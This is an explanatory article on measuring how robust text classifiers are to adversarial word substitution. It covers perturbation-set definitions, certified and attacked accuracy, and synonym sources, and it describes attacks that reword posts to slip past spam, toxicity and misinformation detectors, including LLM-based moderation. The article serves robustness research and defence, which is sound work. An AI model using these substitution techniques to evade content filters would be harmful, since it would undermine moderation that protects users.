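# Adversarial Word Substitution: Measuring the Robustness of Text Classifiers with Hamming-Ball Perturbation Sets

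## Word substitution attacks and what robustness means

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, for instance by deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is favourable. Adversarial word substitution replaces words in a text so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, while a human reader would still put it in the right one. Most classifiers do well on ordinary text, but that accuracy is a poor guide to how they behave when somebody picks words to fool them. Researchers therefore measure robustness separately, as roughly how many of a classifier's correct answers stay correct under every rewording the test permits.

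### From text to label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which can be characters or fragments of words but here are whole words by default. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have embeddings that lie close together, and many attacks use this to find replacement words, according to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021). The rest of the network turns the sequence of embeddings into one score per class. In the notation of *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a text $x = \langle w_1, \dots, w_N \rangle$ becomes $v_x = \langle v_{w_1}, \dots, v_{w_N} \rangle$, and the network estimates a probability $p(y \mid v_x)$ for each label $y$. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

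Replacing one word therefore changes one vector in the sequence, and how much that matters depends on the network. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested several models, including a very simple one that averages the word vectors of a review and passes the average through two further layers. If the review has $L$ words and one of them changes from $w$ to $w'$, the average moves by $(v_{w'} - v_w)/L$. This is a small change in a 200-word review, but twenty substitutions can all move the average in the same direction, and a single one may be enough to change the predicted class of a review already near the border between two classes. Networks that take word order into account do not necessarily dilute each word's effect so evenly.

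One of their examples uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text, with ordinary training on IMDB film reviews. The network correctly classified a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the prediction to positive. In 92% of the reviews on which their attack succeeded against this network, the network had originally given the correct class more than 70% probability, so the attack does not work only where the classifier was nearly undecided.

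Large language models can also classify text, even without task-specific training. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes how the model receives an instruction together with the text and answers in ordinary words, which a further step maps to a class label. The same question about robustness therefore arises. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that praises an airline's response to delayed flights as "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change the sentiment label a language model assigns.

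"Polite" and "thoughtful" don't mean quite the same thing, and the difference matters because an adversarial example is a text from the permitted set that the classifier gets wrong *although the right label has not changed*. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the prediction. Only people can really check whether the right label has stayed the same. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment.

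### Why text needs a different measure from images

Adversarial examples first attracted wide attention in image recognition. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts the best-known case, in which slight changes to the pixels of a panda photograph moved a network from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, though the picture looked the same to a person. A classifier is robust at an image $x$ if it gives the same label to every image $x'$ with $\lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small fixed number and the double bars stand for some standard measure of distance. This definition works for images because pixel values are continuous and nobody notices a small change in each of them.

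Alzantot and colleagues point out that a reader can see every change to a sentence, and that a word can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) nevertheless tried the image method on text in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*. They took a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle and applied an attack that nudges every input value in the direction that raises the classifier's error. The label changed from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but stray letters replaced the spaces in the text. When they altered only the most influential characters, the text still contained misspellings such as "purboce" for "purpose".

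One could keep the image definition and apply the noise to the embeddings, which are continuous. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this makes the robustness property ill-posed for language. A vocabulary is finite, so almost every vector in a ball around a word's embedding belongs to no word. A classifier can be right on every real word in the ball and still fail the test because of one of these other vectors. The test is conservative, since a classifier that passes it is also robust to every real word in the ball. But the ball has to stop growing at the first misclassified vector, so it may contain far fewer words than the classifier can handle. (Some proof methods do enclose words in a continuous region, but only as a means of calculation, and the words themselves still define what the attacker may do.) Distance between embeddings is also not the same as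 distance in meaning. "Good" and "bad", for example, often lie close together because they occur in similar contexts.

The usual substitute is to count changed words. For two texts of equal length $n$, the Hamming distance is the number of positions at which they differ:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \ne x'_i].$$

The review with "discovered" is at distance 1 from the review with "found". Many papers call this the $L_0$ distance. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, describe the result of at most $r$ replacements as an adversarial example within an $L_0$ distance of $r$. All texts within distance $r$ of the original form a Hamming ball of radius $r$, where $r$ is the attacker's budget. The distance is a whole number that anyone can verify, and it does not depend on the tested classifier's embeddings.

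Hamming distance ignores meaning, so replacing "good" with "terrific" counts as one change, and so does replacing it with "bad". According to Alzantot and colleagues, earlier work that only minimised the number of replacements produced incoherent texts. Researchers therefore usually combine a limit on the number of replacements with a list of allowed replacements for each word, and both choices strongly affect the result. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two replacements under strict conditions on similarity and part of speech, and could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the test sentences it had classified correctly. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to up to 20% of the words of a film review, with a looser list, and succeeded on 97%. The classifiers and texts also differed, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the rules, but each is hard to interpret without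 knowing the rules behind it.

The budget on how many words can change is optional. Jia and colleagues let every word change at once, each to a word on its own list, which is more like adding faint noise across a whole image. With or without a budget, word substitution covers only some of the ways to reword a text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that robustness around "the movie was good" can cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller".

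### A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof

An attack searches the permitted set for an adversarial example, while a certificate is a proof that the set contains none. A successful attack settles that the classifier is not robust on that input, since anyone can check the example it found. If the attack fails, a different or longer search might still find one.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth et al., 2019) illustrates the difference between attacking a classifier and proving it robust. In its example, an attacker may introduce up to three typos into the sentence "you've seen them a million times", each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. This allows 2,951 variants. One can search them heuristically, run the classifier on all of them, or compute bounds on the network's output that hold for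 all of them. The first method is an attack, and the other two prove robustness when they succeed. On this sentence, the HotFlip attack failed to change the prediction, but testing every variant showed that replacing "seen" with "sern" flipped it from negative to positive.

The discrepancy was large over the whole test set. A character-level model trained on HotFlip's output kept 74.9% accuracy when HotFlip attacked it, but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues checked every variant. So for roughly half of all test sentences, an adversarial example existed that HotFlip failed to find. It seems relevant that the model had been trained against this same attack.

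For word substitutions in the same experiment, the figures were 76.8% and 74.6%, a much smaller gap. This does not establish that attacks on words are reliable, because a search has fewer variants to miss in a small set. With three changes allowed, the largest set of word variants for any sentence had 5,136 members, compared with 1,436,026 for characters. Even so, HotFlip missed a review whose label flipped when "gives" replaced "provides". Longer texts with more synonyms can have too many variants to run a classifier on them all. Under the rules of Jia and colleagues, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$.

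Researchers still use weak attacks. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applied a preset list of alterations to text messages and found that they barely changed a spam filter's confidence. The paper describes this as limited evidence and calls for tests on many more messages. A preset list does not search for the filter's weak points, so its failure is almost no evidence that the filter is robust.

A certificate holds against any attack method, including ones not yet invented, but it covers only the texts in the permitted set. A substitute word missing from the list may still fool the classifier. Certificates based on random sampling also have a small, stated probability of error. A failed proof does not show that an adversarial example exists, because the bounds on the network's output may have been too loose.

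### Three accuracies and their order

The quantity one would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right on every text of their permitted set. When the sets are too large to enumerate, one can approach it from both sides. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a proof of robustness has succeeded. They always stand in this order:

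$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If a valid proof covers a test input, the classifier is right on every text in its perturbation set, so the input counts towards robust accuracy. Any input that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards accuracy under attack, because the classifier is right on whichever text in the set the attack finds. The share of inputs covered by a valid proof is therefore at most the robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy also can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the set includes the original text.

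The argument holds only if all three numbers refer to the same classifier, test inputs and permitted set. An attack that uses substitutions outside the set can push accuracy under attack below robust accuracy, and certified accuracy for a smaller set can exceed robust accuracy. If a certificate has some probability of being wrong, so does the left-hand inequality.

Jia and colleagues report both bounds for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews, after three kinds of training.

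| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly substituted copies of the training texts added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To minimise a bound on the worst-case error | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The last row determines robust accuracy to within a percentage point. The first row leaves a wider gap, but its upper bound of 7.9% is low enough to show that the model is not robust. In the middle row, robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between zero and a third. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound, or a tighter proof might raise the lower one, but we can't tell which from the two numbers alone. Robust accuracy in the last row is good, but accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

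Many papers instead report an attack's success rate, usually as a share of the inputs that the classifier classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack is then ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate. The classifier that Alzantot and colleagues attacked had 90% accuracy, and the attack had a 97% success rate, so accuracy under attack would be about 0.90 × 0.03, or 2.7%.

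### A short history

Attacks on simple spam filters date back to 2004 and 2005, according to Ebrahimi and colleagues, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks that read sequences. In 2017 Liang and colleagues fooled character-level and word-level classifiers by inserting, modifying and removing phrases, and Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, deleted, replaced or added the words that mattered most to the prediction. HotFlip then used the network's gradients to choose which character or word to swap, and in 2018 Alzantot and colleagues built an attack that uses near-synonyms and needs no access to the network's internals. The first certificates for neural text classifiers came in September 2019, when Jia and colleagues at Stanford and Huang and colleagues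 at DeepMind both adapted a technique from image recognition that passes ranges of values through a network instead of single values. The networks in this early work were small by present standards. Wang and colleagues have since certified large language models by random sampling, while Bouri and colleagues were still deriving tighter bounds for the older kinds of network in 2026.

### Who needs the measurement

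Robustness is most clearly needed when someone gains from a wrong label. A spammer wants a message that passes the filter and still sells the product, so, as Liang and colleagues observe, the spammer has a reason to preserve its meaning. Similarly, in content moderation, Chai and colleagues describe a user who rewords a flagged post until it gets past the detector. One of the published word-level attacks they collect cut a misinformation detector's accuracy from 77.8% to 22.7%. Another replaced words in machine-written text with synonyms, and a detector's score for telling it apart from human writing fell from 99.63% to 51.06%, where guessing would score 50%.

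Newer classifiers are also vulnerable. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, write that adversarial changes can reduce the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers to nearly zero. Their study includes Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter moderation model. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report success rates above 99% against several misinformation classifiers, including one trained adversarially. Their attack can delete words as well as replace them, so this figure does not directly apply to a test that allows only substitution.

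Fewer people have an obvious reason to attack news and review classifiers, but measuring their robustness is still informative. If replacing "found" with "discovered" changes how a classifier labels a film review, the classifier has picked up something other than the reviewer's opinion. Jia and colleagues call robustness to such substitutions necessary, but not sufficient, for a model that truly understands language. The same reasoning applies to organisations that sort text by prompting a general-purpose language model. They often have not trained a classifier of their own and may not have access to the model's internals. Without that access, they cannot use some of the proofs and are left with attacks and random sampling.

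## Defining the perturbation set: budget, positions and replacement words

Measuring robustness first requires defining the set of texts that the attacker may produce. This set depends on which positions the attacker may change, which replacement words are allowed at each position, and how many positions may change at once.

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be a text of $n$ words. The index set $I$ contains the positions open to the attacker. For each position $i$ in $I$, the candidate set $S(x,i)$ lists the words that may stand there, always including the original word $x_i$. The budget $r$ is the largest number of positions at which the new text may differ from the old one. The perturbation set is then

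$$B_r(x) = \{\, x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for } i \in I,\;\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin I,\;\; d(x,x') \le r \,\},$$

where $d$ is the Hamming distance. Since every candidate set includes the original word, the attacker can leave any position alone, and $x$ itself always belongs to the set. A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ if $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $B_r(x)$, where $y$ is the right label.

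In the text "a dull and lengthy film", suppose the attacker may replace "dull" with "boring" or "tedious", "lengthy" with "long", and "film" with "movie". With $r = 1$, the set has five members: the original and four texts with a single change. With $r = 2$, it has ten. "A boring and long movie" needs three changes, so it enters only at $r = 3$, when the set reaches its full size of twelve.

Adding positions, adding candidates or raising the budget can only enlarge the set, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. A proof of robustness for one set also covers every subset, and an adversarial example from one set belongs to every set that contains it. But often neither of two sets contains the other. For example, one might allow three words to be replaced with near-synonyms, and another might allow one word to be replaced with any word in the dictionary. High robust accuracy on the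 first set does not guarantee high robust accuracy on the second.

### The sets that researchers use

Jia and colleagues set no budget, so $r$ equals the number of open positions and the perturbation set is the full substitution set. Its size is the product of the sizes of the candidate sets. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ versions, about as many as 32 or 33 open positions with nine options each would give, and the largest set for any review has $10^{271}$ members.

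Jia and colleagues also make the candidate words at each position depend only on the original text, so one can check whether a given $x'$ belongs to the perturbation set by looking at each position separately. In the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the attacker substitutes one word at a time and computes the next candidates from the current text. Changing one word can therefore change which substitutions are allowed elsewhere, and whether a text is permitted depends on the steps that lead to it. Jia and colleagues call the result a hard-to-define attack surface.

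In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) certify classifiers against an attacker with a budget of $R$, who can change at most $R$ of the $L$ words in a sentence, each to an entry in a synonym table. The entries depend only on the word, so "fine" has the same synonyms in a weather report as in a court report. The relation is also symmetric, so if the attacker can replace one word with another, the reverse replacement is allowed too. In their experiments they set $R = L$, which gives the full substitution set again. Their certified accuracies therefore also hold for every smaller budget, but may understate what the same method could certify at two or three changes.

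Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) come closest to the general formula in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They specify which positions can be perturbed and a set of candidate words for each. $\Omega(X)$ is the full substitution set of a text $X$, and $\Omega_r(X)$ is the part of it within Hamming distance $r$ of $X$. They can then ask how large $r$ can become before the classifier fails, whereas a test on the full set shows only whether it fails.

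If every candidate set is the whole vocabulary, the perturbation set is the plain Hamming ball. It needs no synonym list, so two researchers with the same vocabulary will always get the same set. For a 17-word sentence and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it has 339,984 members at $r = 1$ and about $5.4 \times 10^{10}$ at $r = 2$. Many of them are nonsense, and some reverse the right label, so a good classifier *should* change its prediction for some members when the text is short. Requiring the same prediction for every member is more reasonable for a long review, where one word seldom determines the label.

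La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measure distance between embeddings instead. For a chosen index set $I$ they define

$$\mathrm{Ball}(x,\epsilon) = \{\, x' : \lVert x_I - x'_I \rVert_p \le \epsilon,\;\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin I \,\},$$

where $x$ now stands for the sequence of word vectors and $x_I$ for the part of it at the open positions. Here the size of $I$ limits how many words can change, and $\epsilon$ does the job of the candidate lists by limiting how far the vectors may move.

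An index set can come from the task itself. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change only the hypothesis, although they note that one could allow changes to the premise too. An index set can also come from a filter. Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, first discard words that carry little meaning, then let the attacker choose among the remaining positions. Allowing changes to the discarded words as well makes the perturbation set larger, even if the budget and the synonym list stay the same.

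### Fixed positions and free positions

An index set and a budget can both limit the attacker to two changes, but they restrict the attacker differently. If $I = \{2, 7\}$, the attacker may change only the second and seventh words. If every position is open and $r = 2$, the attacker can choose the two positions where changes do the most damage, so a classifier that resists the first attacker may still fail against the second.

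The two kinds of set are closely related, though. Write $F_J(x)$ for the set in which the positions in $J$ may all change at once and the others stay fixed. Then, for any budget $r$ up to the number of open positions,

$$B_r(x) = \bigcup_{J \subseteq I,\; |J| = r} F_J(x).$$

Any text in $B_r(x)$ differs from $x$ in at most $r$ open positions. These positions, together with others from $I$ if there are fewer than $r$, form an index set $J$ of size $r$, so the text belongs to $F_J(x)$. Conversely, any text in $F_J(x)$ differs from $x$ only inside $J$, so in at most $r$ positions. The Hamming ball is therefore the union of the fixed-position sets over all index sets of size $r$, and a classifier is robust on the ball exactly when it is robust on every one of these sets.

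Work on images relies on the same fact, because an attacker who may alter a few pixels also chooses from a Hamming ball. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces checking a ball to one check for each set of $t$ pixels, but describes this as infeasible in practice for $t > 2$ because there are too many sets. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, put the number of five-pixel sets in a 28 by 28 image at about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$. Texts have fewer positions. Twelve open positions give only 220 sets of three, though a 231-word review with every word open gives about two million.

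Using larger index sets reduces the number needed to cover the ball. For example, dividing twelve positions into four groups of three and joining the groups two at a time gives six blocks of six positions. Any two positions lie together in at least one block, so a classifier that is robust on all six blocks is robust at $r = 2$, without 66 separate checks on pairs. However, a block check allows all six positions to change together, so it can fail even when the classifier is robust on the whole ball. Allowing at most two substitutions in each block removes this problem, because the six smaller balls together contain exactly the texts of the original one.

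Deng and colleagues build their method on this kind of split, using sets that lie between fixed and free positions. Each set has a focus set of pixels and a limit on how many changes may fall outside it. In their example, with eight pixels and a budget of four, at most two of the changed pixels may lie outside the focus set $\{1, 3, 7, 8\}$. The same form could describe an attacker who may change up to four words of a news item but at most two outside its headline.

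The union also determines the shape of the ball. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) draw the ball for an input of three numbers, two of which may change, as three planes that cross at the original input. The shape is not convex, since the midpoint between points on two different planes usually lies on none of the three. The balls common in image research, which limit the size of the changes, are convex, and many proof methods depend on convexity. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen say their results carry over to text classifiers if the network embeds each word independently of the others.

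### How many texts the set contains

Suppose $m$ positions are open and each has $k$ alternatives besides the original word. To build a text with exactly $j$ changes, choose the $j$ positions, which one can do in $\binom{m}{j}$ ways, and then pick one of $k$ alternatives at each, which gives $k^j$ possibilities. Adding up over all permitted values of $j$ gives

$$|B_r(x)| = \sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom{m}{j} k^j.$$

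When $r = m$, the sum equals $(1+k)^m$ by the binomial theorem, which is the size of the full substitution set. For twelve open positions with eight alternatives each, the numbers are as follows.

| Budget $r$ | Texts with exactly $r$ changes | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 97 |
| 2 | 4,224 | 4,321 |
| 3 | 112,640 | 116,961 |
| none | – | $9^{12} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{11}$ |

A budget of three substitutions ($r = 3$) keeps roughly one in 2.4 million of the texts in the full substitution set, few enough to run a classifier on all of them. Of these texts, 96% have exactly three changes, so a text drawn at random from the set will nearly always use the whole budget.

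Real candidate sets differ in size. If position $i$ has $k_i$ alternatives, the number of texts with exactly $j$ changes is the coefficient of $t^j$ in the product $\prod_{i \in I}(1 + k_i t)$. For "the dull and lengthy film", the product is $(1+2t)(1+t)(1+t) = 1 + 4t + 5t^2 + 2t^3$. The running sums of its coefficients give the totals of 5, 10 and 12 found above for up to one, two and three changes.

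Published sizes do not always use this count. Yang and colleagues, for example, use the simpler upper bound $\binom{m}{r} v^r$, where $v$ is the size of the largest candidate set, including the original word. With $m = 12$, $v = 9$ and $r = 2$, the bound is 5,346, while the exact count is 4,321. The bound is larger because it includes 81 texts for each of the 66 pairs of positions, which counts the original text 66 times and every text with a single change eleven times. It is still good enough to show, as they intend, that the number of texts grows only as a power of the text's length when $r$ is fixed. This no longer holds if $r$ grows with the text's length.

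Sun and Ruan give the number of texts with $p$ changes as $\frac{|Q|!}{(|Q|-p)!}\, z^p$, where $Q$ is the set of open positions and $z$ is the number of synonyms per position. This formula counts ordered choices of positions, so it counts each text $p!$ times. For example, changing the second word and then the seventh produces the same text as changing them in the other order. With twelve positions, eight synonyms and three changes, the formula gives 675,840, which is six times the number of distinct texts.

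### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers up, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. For one positive review the total is 1.5. This is the margin, the lead of the right class over its rival. Four positions are open. At the first, the worst candidate lowers the total by 0.9, perhaps by replacing a word worth 1.1 with a near-synonym worth 0.2. At the other three positions the worst candidates lower it by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

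Since each word contributes separately, the attacker does best by spending the budget on the positions with the largest drops. If $M$ is the margin and $\Delta_{(1)} \ge \Delta_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the drops in descending order, the lowest margin within budget $r$ is

$$M_r = M - \left(\Delta_{(1)} + \dots + \Delta_{(r)}\right).$$

| Budget $r$ | Lowest margin, all four positions open | Lowest margin, first position fixed |
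|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.7 | (only three positions open) |

If all four positions can be changed, the classifier is safe at $r = 1$ but not at $r = 2$. If the first position is fixed, substitutions at the other three lower the margin of 1.5 by only 1.3 in total, so the classifier is safe at every budget. Changing only the first position is also harmless, since it lowers the margin by 0.9 and leaves 0.6. Of the six pairs of positions, only the first and second together bring the margin below zero. A researcher who tested randomly chosen pairs would miss this one fairly often and wrongly report that the classifier withstands two substitutions.

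The outcome can even depend on how one treats ties. If the second position is fixed instead of the first, the remaining drops are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the margin can fall to exactly zero. Huang and colleagues verify only that the right class scores at least as high as the others, so this review passes. Deng and colleagues require a strictly positive margin, so it fails under their definition. Exact ties are rare in a trained network, but anyone who wants two programs to agree on every input should choose the rule beforehand.

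Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove the general version for linear functions. Over a Hamming ball of radius $t$, the minimum of such a function depends on the sum of the $t$ lowest contributions from single positions. Most text classifiers are not linear in their words, so this shortcut does not apply to them directly. Two replacements may each have no effect on a network's output alone but change its prediction together, and the single-word drops would not reveal this. Some proof methods therefore bound the network's margin from below with a linear function and apply the sum to that function.

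### Conventions that change the reported number

Two papers can report different radii for the same classifier and text because they define the radius differently. In the example above, the classifier is safe up to a budget of 1, and the nearest adversarial example is at distance 2. Yang and colleagues would call the radius 1, because they define it by the absence of adversarial examples. Sun and Ruan treat the minimum Hamming distance to an adversarial example as the maximal safe radius, which gives 2, although another definition in their paper describes a radius within which no adversarial example exists.

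The confusion probably comes from continuous spaces, where the two ideas coincide. La Malfa and colleagues define the maximal safe radius both as the distance to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, and as the largest $\epsilon$ for which every point in the ball keeps its class. Hamming distances, however, are whole numbers, so the largest safe distance is one less than the smallest unsafe one. Here "safe radius" always means the largest safe distance. An attack that succeeds with two replacements therefore shows that the safe radius is at most 1.

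Some texts have no adversarial example at any distance. With the first position fixed, the review in the example has a safe radius of 3 because only three positions can change. Its distance to the nearest adversarial example is infinite, or undefined, so averages need a rule for such texts. A short text with few open positions can also have a low safe radius even though no allowed substitution fools the classifier.

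The definition of robustness must also cover texts that the classifier gets wrong before any words are replaced. Yang and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, compare every prediction with the correct label, so these texts are not robust at any budget. La Malfa and colleagues compare predictions with the classifier's original prediction, so a review that stays in the same wrong category under every allowed substitution counts as robust. This can be useful for studying stability, but the share of stable texts is not robust accuracy and may even exceed ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues define certified accuracy at level $\delta$ as the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least $\delta$. This share should equal ordinary accuracy at $\delta = 0$, so misclassified inputs must have a negative radius or be excluded from the count in some other way.

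A budget can be a count or a percentage of words. One attack that Yang and colleagues describe allows at most $\tau n$ changed words in a text of $n$ words, where $\tau$ is a chosen share. They point out that converting between the two kinds of budget is easy for a single text. The average text lengths that La Malfa and colleagues give for three common datasets show that the two behave quite differently over a whole test set.

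| Dataset | Average length in words | Whole words in a 10% budget | Three words as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 17 | 1 | 18% |
| AG News (news items) | 37 | 3 | 8% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 231 | 23 | 1.3% |

Three changes can alter much of an SST sentence but very little of an average IMDB review. A 10% budget scales with text length, but it allows 23 changes in the average review, which makes the perturbation set far too large to enumerate. Lengths also vary within a dataset, so robust accuracy at 10% combines results for texts with very different budgets. The longest IMDB review has 2,315 words, and the attacker could change 231 of them, about as many words as an average review contains.

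The percentage also needs a stated base. Yang and colleagues take it over all $n$ words, including those the attacker may not change. If only half the positions are open, a limit of 20% of the words allows changes to 40% of the open ones. Truncation also affects the number of changes allowed. La Malfa and colleagues consider at most 100 words of an IMDB review, so a 10% limit would allow at most ten changes, even if the full review would have allowed fifty.

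Researchers also disagree about which unit to count. Huang and colleagues count words in some experiments and characters in others. Both are easy to see in the text, but language models usually read subword tokens. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of "revolution", which with a suitable vocabulary can be one token, the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. A tokeniser normally picks one of these by a fixed rule, and the result is called the canonical tokenisation.

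Replacing one word may therefore change several tokens. It may also change the number of tokens, which leaves the Hamming distance undefined because it compares sequences position by position. If a three-token synonym replaces a one-token word, for example, every later token shifts by two positions. Edit distance could be used instead, since it allows for insertions and deletions. For word substitution, though, it is simpler to count whole words before the tokeniser runs, so that replacing one word with another counts as one change however many tokens are affected. A two-word replacement such as "came across" for "found" remains outside the set because it changes the number of words.

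Counting changes in words and counting them in tokens can give different distances even when the text stays the same. Steger and colleagues split unchanged text into tokens at random, in ways the tokeniser would not normally choose. This reduced the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which they had trained only on the canonical tokenisation, by 29.8%. These inputs are at distance zero from the original when measured in words, so a perturbation set defined over words does not cover an attacker who can produce them by feeding tokens directly to the model. An attacker who can submit only text cannot produce them, because the tokeniser will split the text in its usual way.

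### Discrete and continuous balls

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska make their objection to embedding noise precise by defining a discrete ball inside the continuous one. Let $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{V})$ be the set of vectors that belong to words in the vocabulary, and let $x$ be the embedding of a text of $l$ words. Then

$$\mathrm{Ball}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, x' : \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \epsilon \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{D\text{-}Ball}_\epsilon(x) = \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{V})^l \cap \mathrm{Ball}_\epsilon(x).$$

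A classifier has continuous robustness if its prediction is the same everywhere in the first set, and discrete robustness if it is the same everywhere in the second. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness because the second set is a subset of the first.

Discrete robustness does not imply continuous robustness, as a one-word text with one-dimensional embeddings shows. Suppose the original word lies at 0, the only other two words lie at 0.4 and 1.0, and the classifier predicts "positive" everywhere except strictly between 0.6 and 0.7. For $\epsilon = 1$, it classifies all three words correctly, so it has discrete robustness. The continuous ball also contains the vector 0.65, where the prediction is wrong, so continuous robustness fails. The largest safe continuous ball ends at 0.6, so it contains the word at 0.4 but excludes the one at 1.0, which the classifier also gets right.

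In the discrete ball, $\epsilon$ limits how far words may move but not how many may move, so the ball is not generally a Hamming ball. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, which takes the largest change in any coordinate, a text is within $\epsilon$ exactly when each of its words is. The discrete ball is then a full substitution set whose candidates at each position are the words within $\epsilon$ of the original. Under the $L_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, all positions share a single allowance, so if one word moves the full distance $\epsilon$, no other word may move. Whether a replacement is allowed at one position therefore depends on what happens at the others, and separate lists for each position cannot describe the set.

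Computing the continuous safe radius exactly is impractical for real networks, so La Malfa and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on it. In their illustration, "odd" lies within the lower bound around "strange", so replacing "strange" with "odd" is certainly safe. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, so the bounds don't show whether that substitution is safe.

Although a continuous proof is conservative, it can sometimes cover the entire vocabulary. The embedding vectors lie in a bounded region, whose diameter is the largest distance between any two of its points. If the safe radius for an index set $I$ exceeds this diameter, no choice of words at those positions can change the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues found such radii for some IMDB reviews, using a convolutional network and an embedding trained for the task. Replacing any single word in these reviews with any other,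 grammatical or not, leaves the prediction unchanged. This is robustness on the plain Hamming ball at $r = 1$, since that ball is the union of the sets in which one fixed position may change. Getting the same guarantee at $r = 2$ with this method would require a separate proof for each pair of positions, or 4,950 proofs for a 100-word text.

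## Choosing replacement words and checking that they keep the label

If a list of allowed replacements omits a word that a real attacker would use, that word goes untested, and the classifier may look more robust than it is. The classifier may look less robust than it is if the list includes a word that changes the correct label, because the test still scores its answer against the old label. Human readers have found such label-changing replacements to be very common in published attacks.

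### Where candidate words come from

Replacement candidates can come from a table of embeddings, by choosing the words whose vectors are nearest to the original word's. In ordinary embeddings, "bad" may be a neighbour of "good". Counter-fitting corrects for this by adjusting a finished table, moving known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. Alzantot and colleagues take their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, as does TextFooler, a later attack that starts with the words that most influence the prediction.

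WordNet, a database of English words, lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for this sense is "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it has "urge" and "advocate". An attack that merges the two lists can produce "I highly urge it". PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, does merge them. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news items and found that only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in some other sense. (Software decided which sense each word had in its sentence, so its mistakes affect these figures.)

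HowNet, another database, breaks word meanings into basic units called sememes. SememePSO, one of the attacks that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested for *Adversarial GLUE*, uses sememes to find replacements. Two words with the same sememes can still differ in strength or attitude.

A masked language model such as BERT learns to predict missing words from the words around them. To find replacements for a word, one can either hide it or leave it visible, then take the model's most likely predictions for that position. These candidates usually fit the sentence, but the method does not favour words with the same meaning. For example, "good" and "dull" both fit in "the film was ___".

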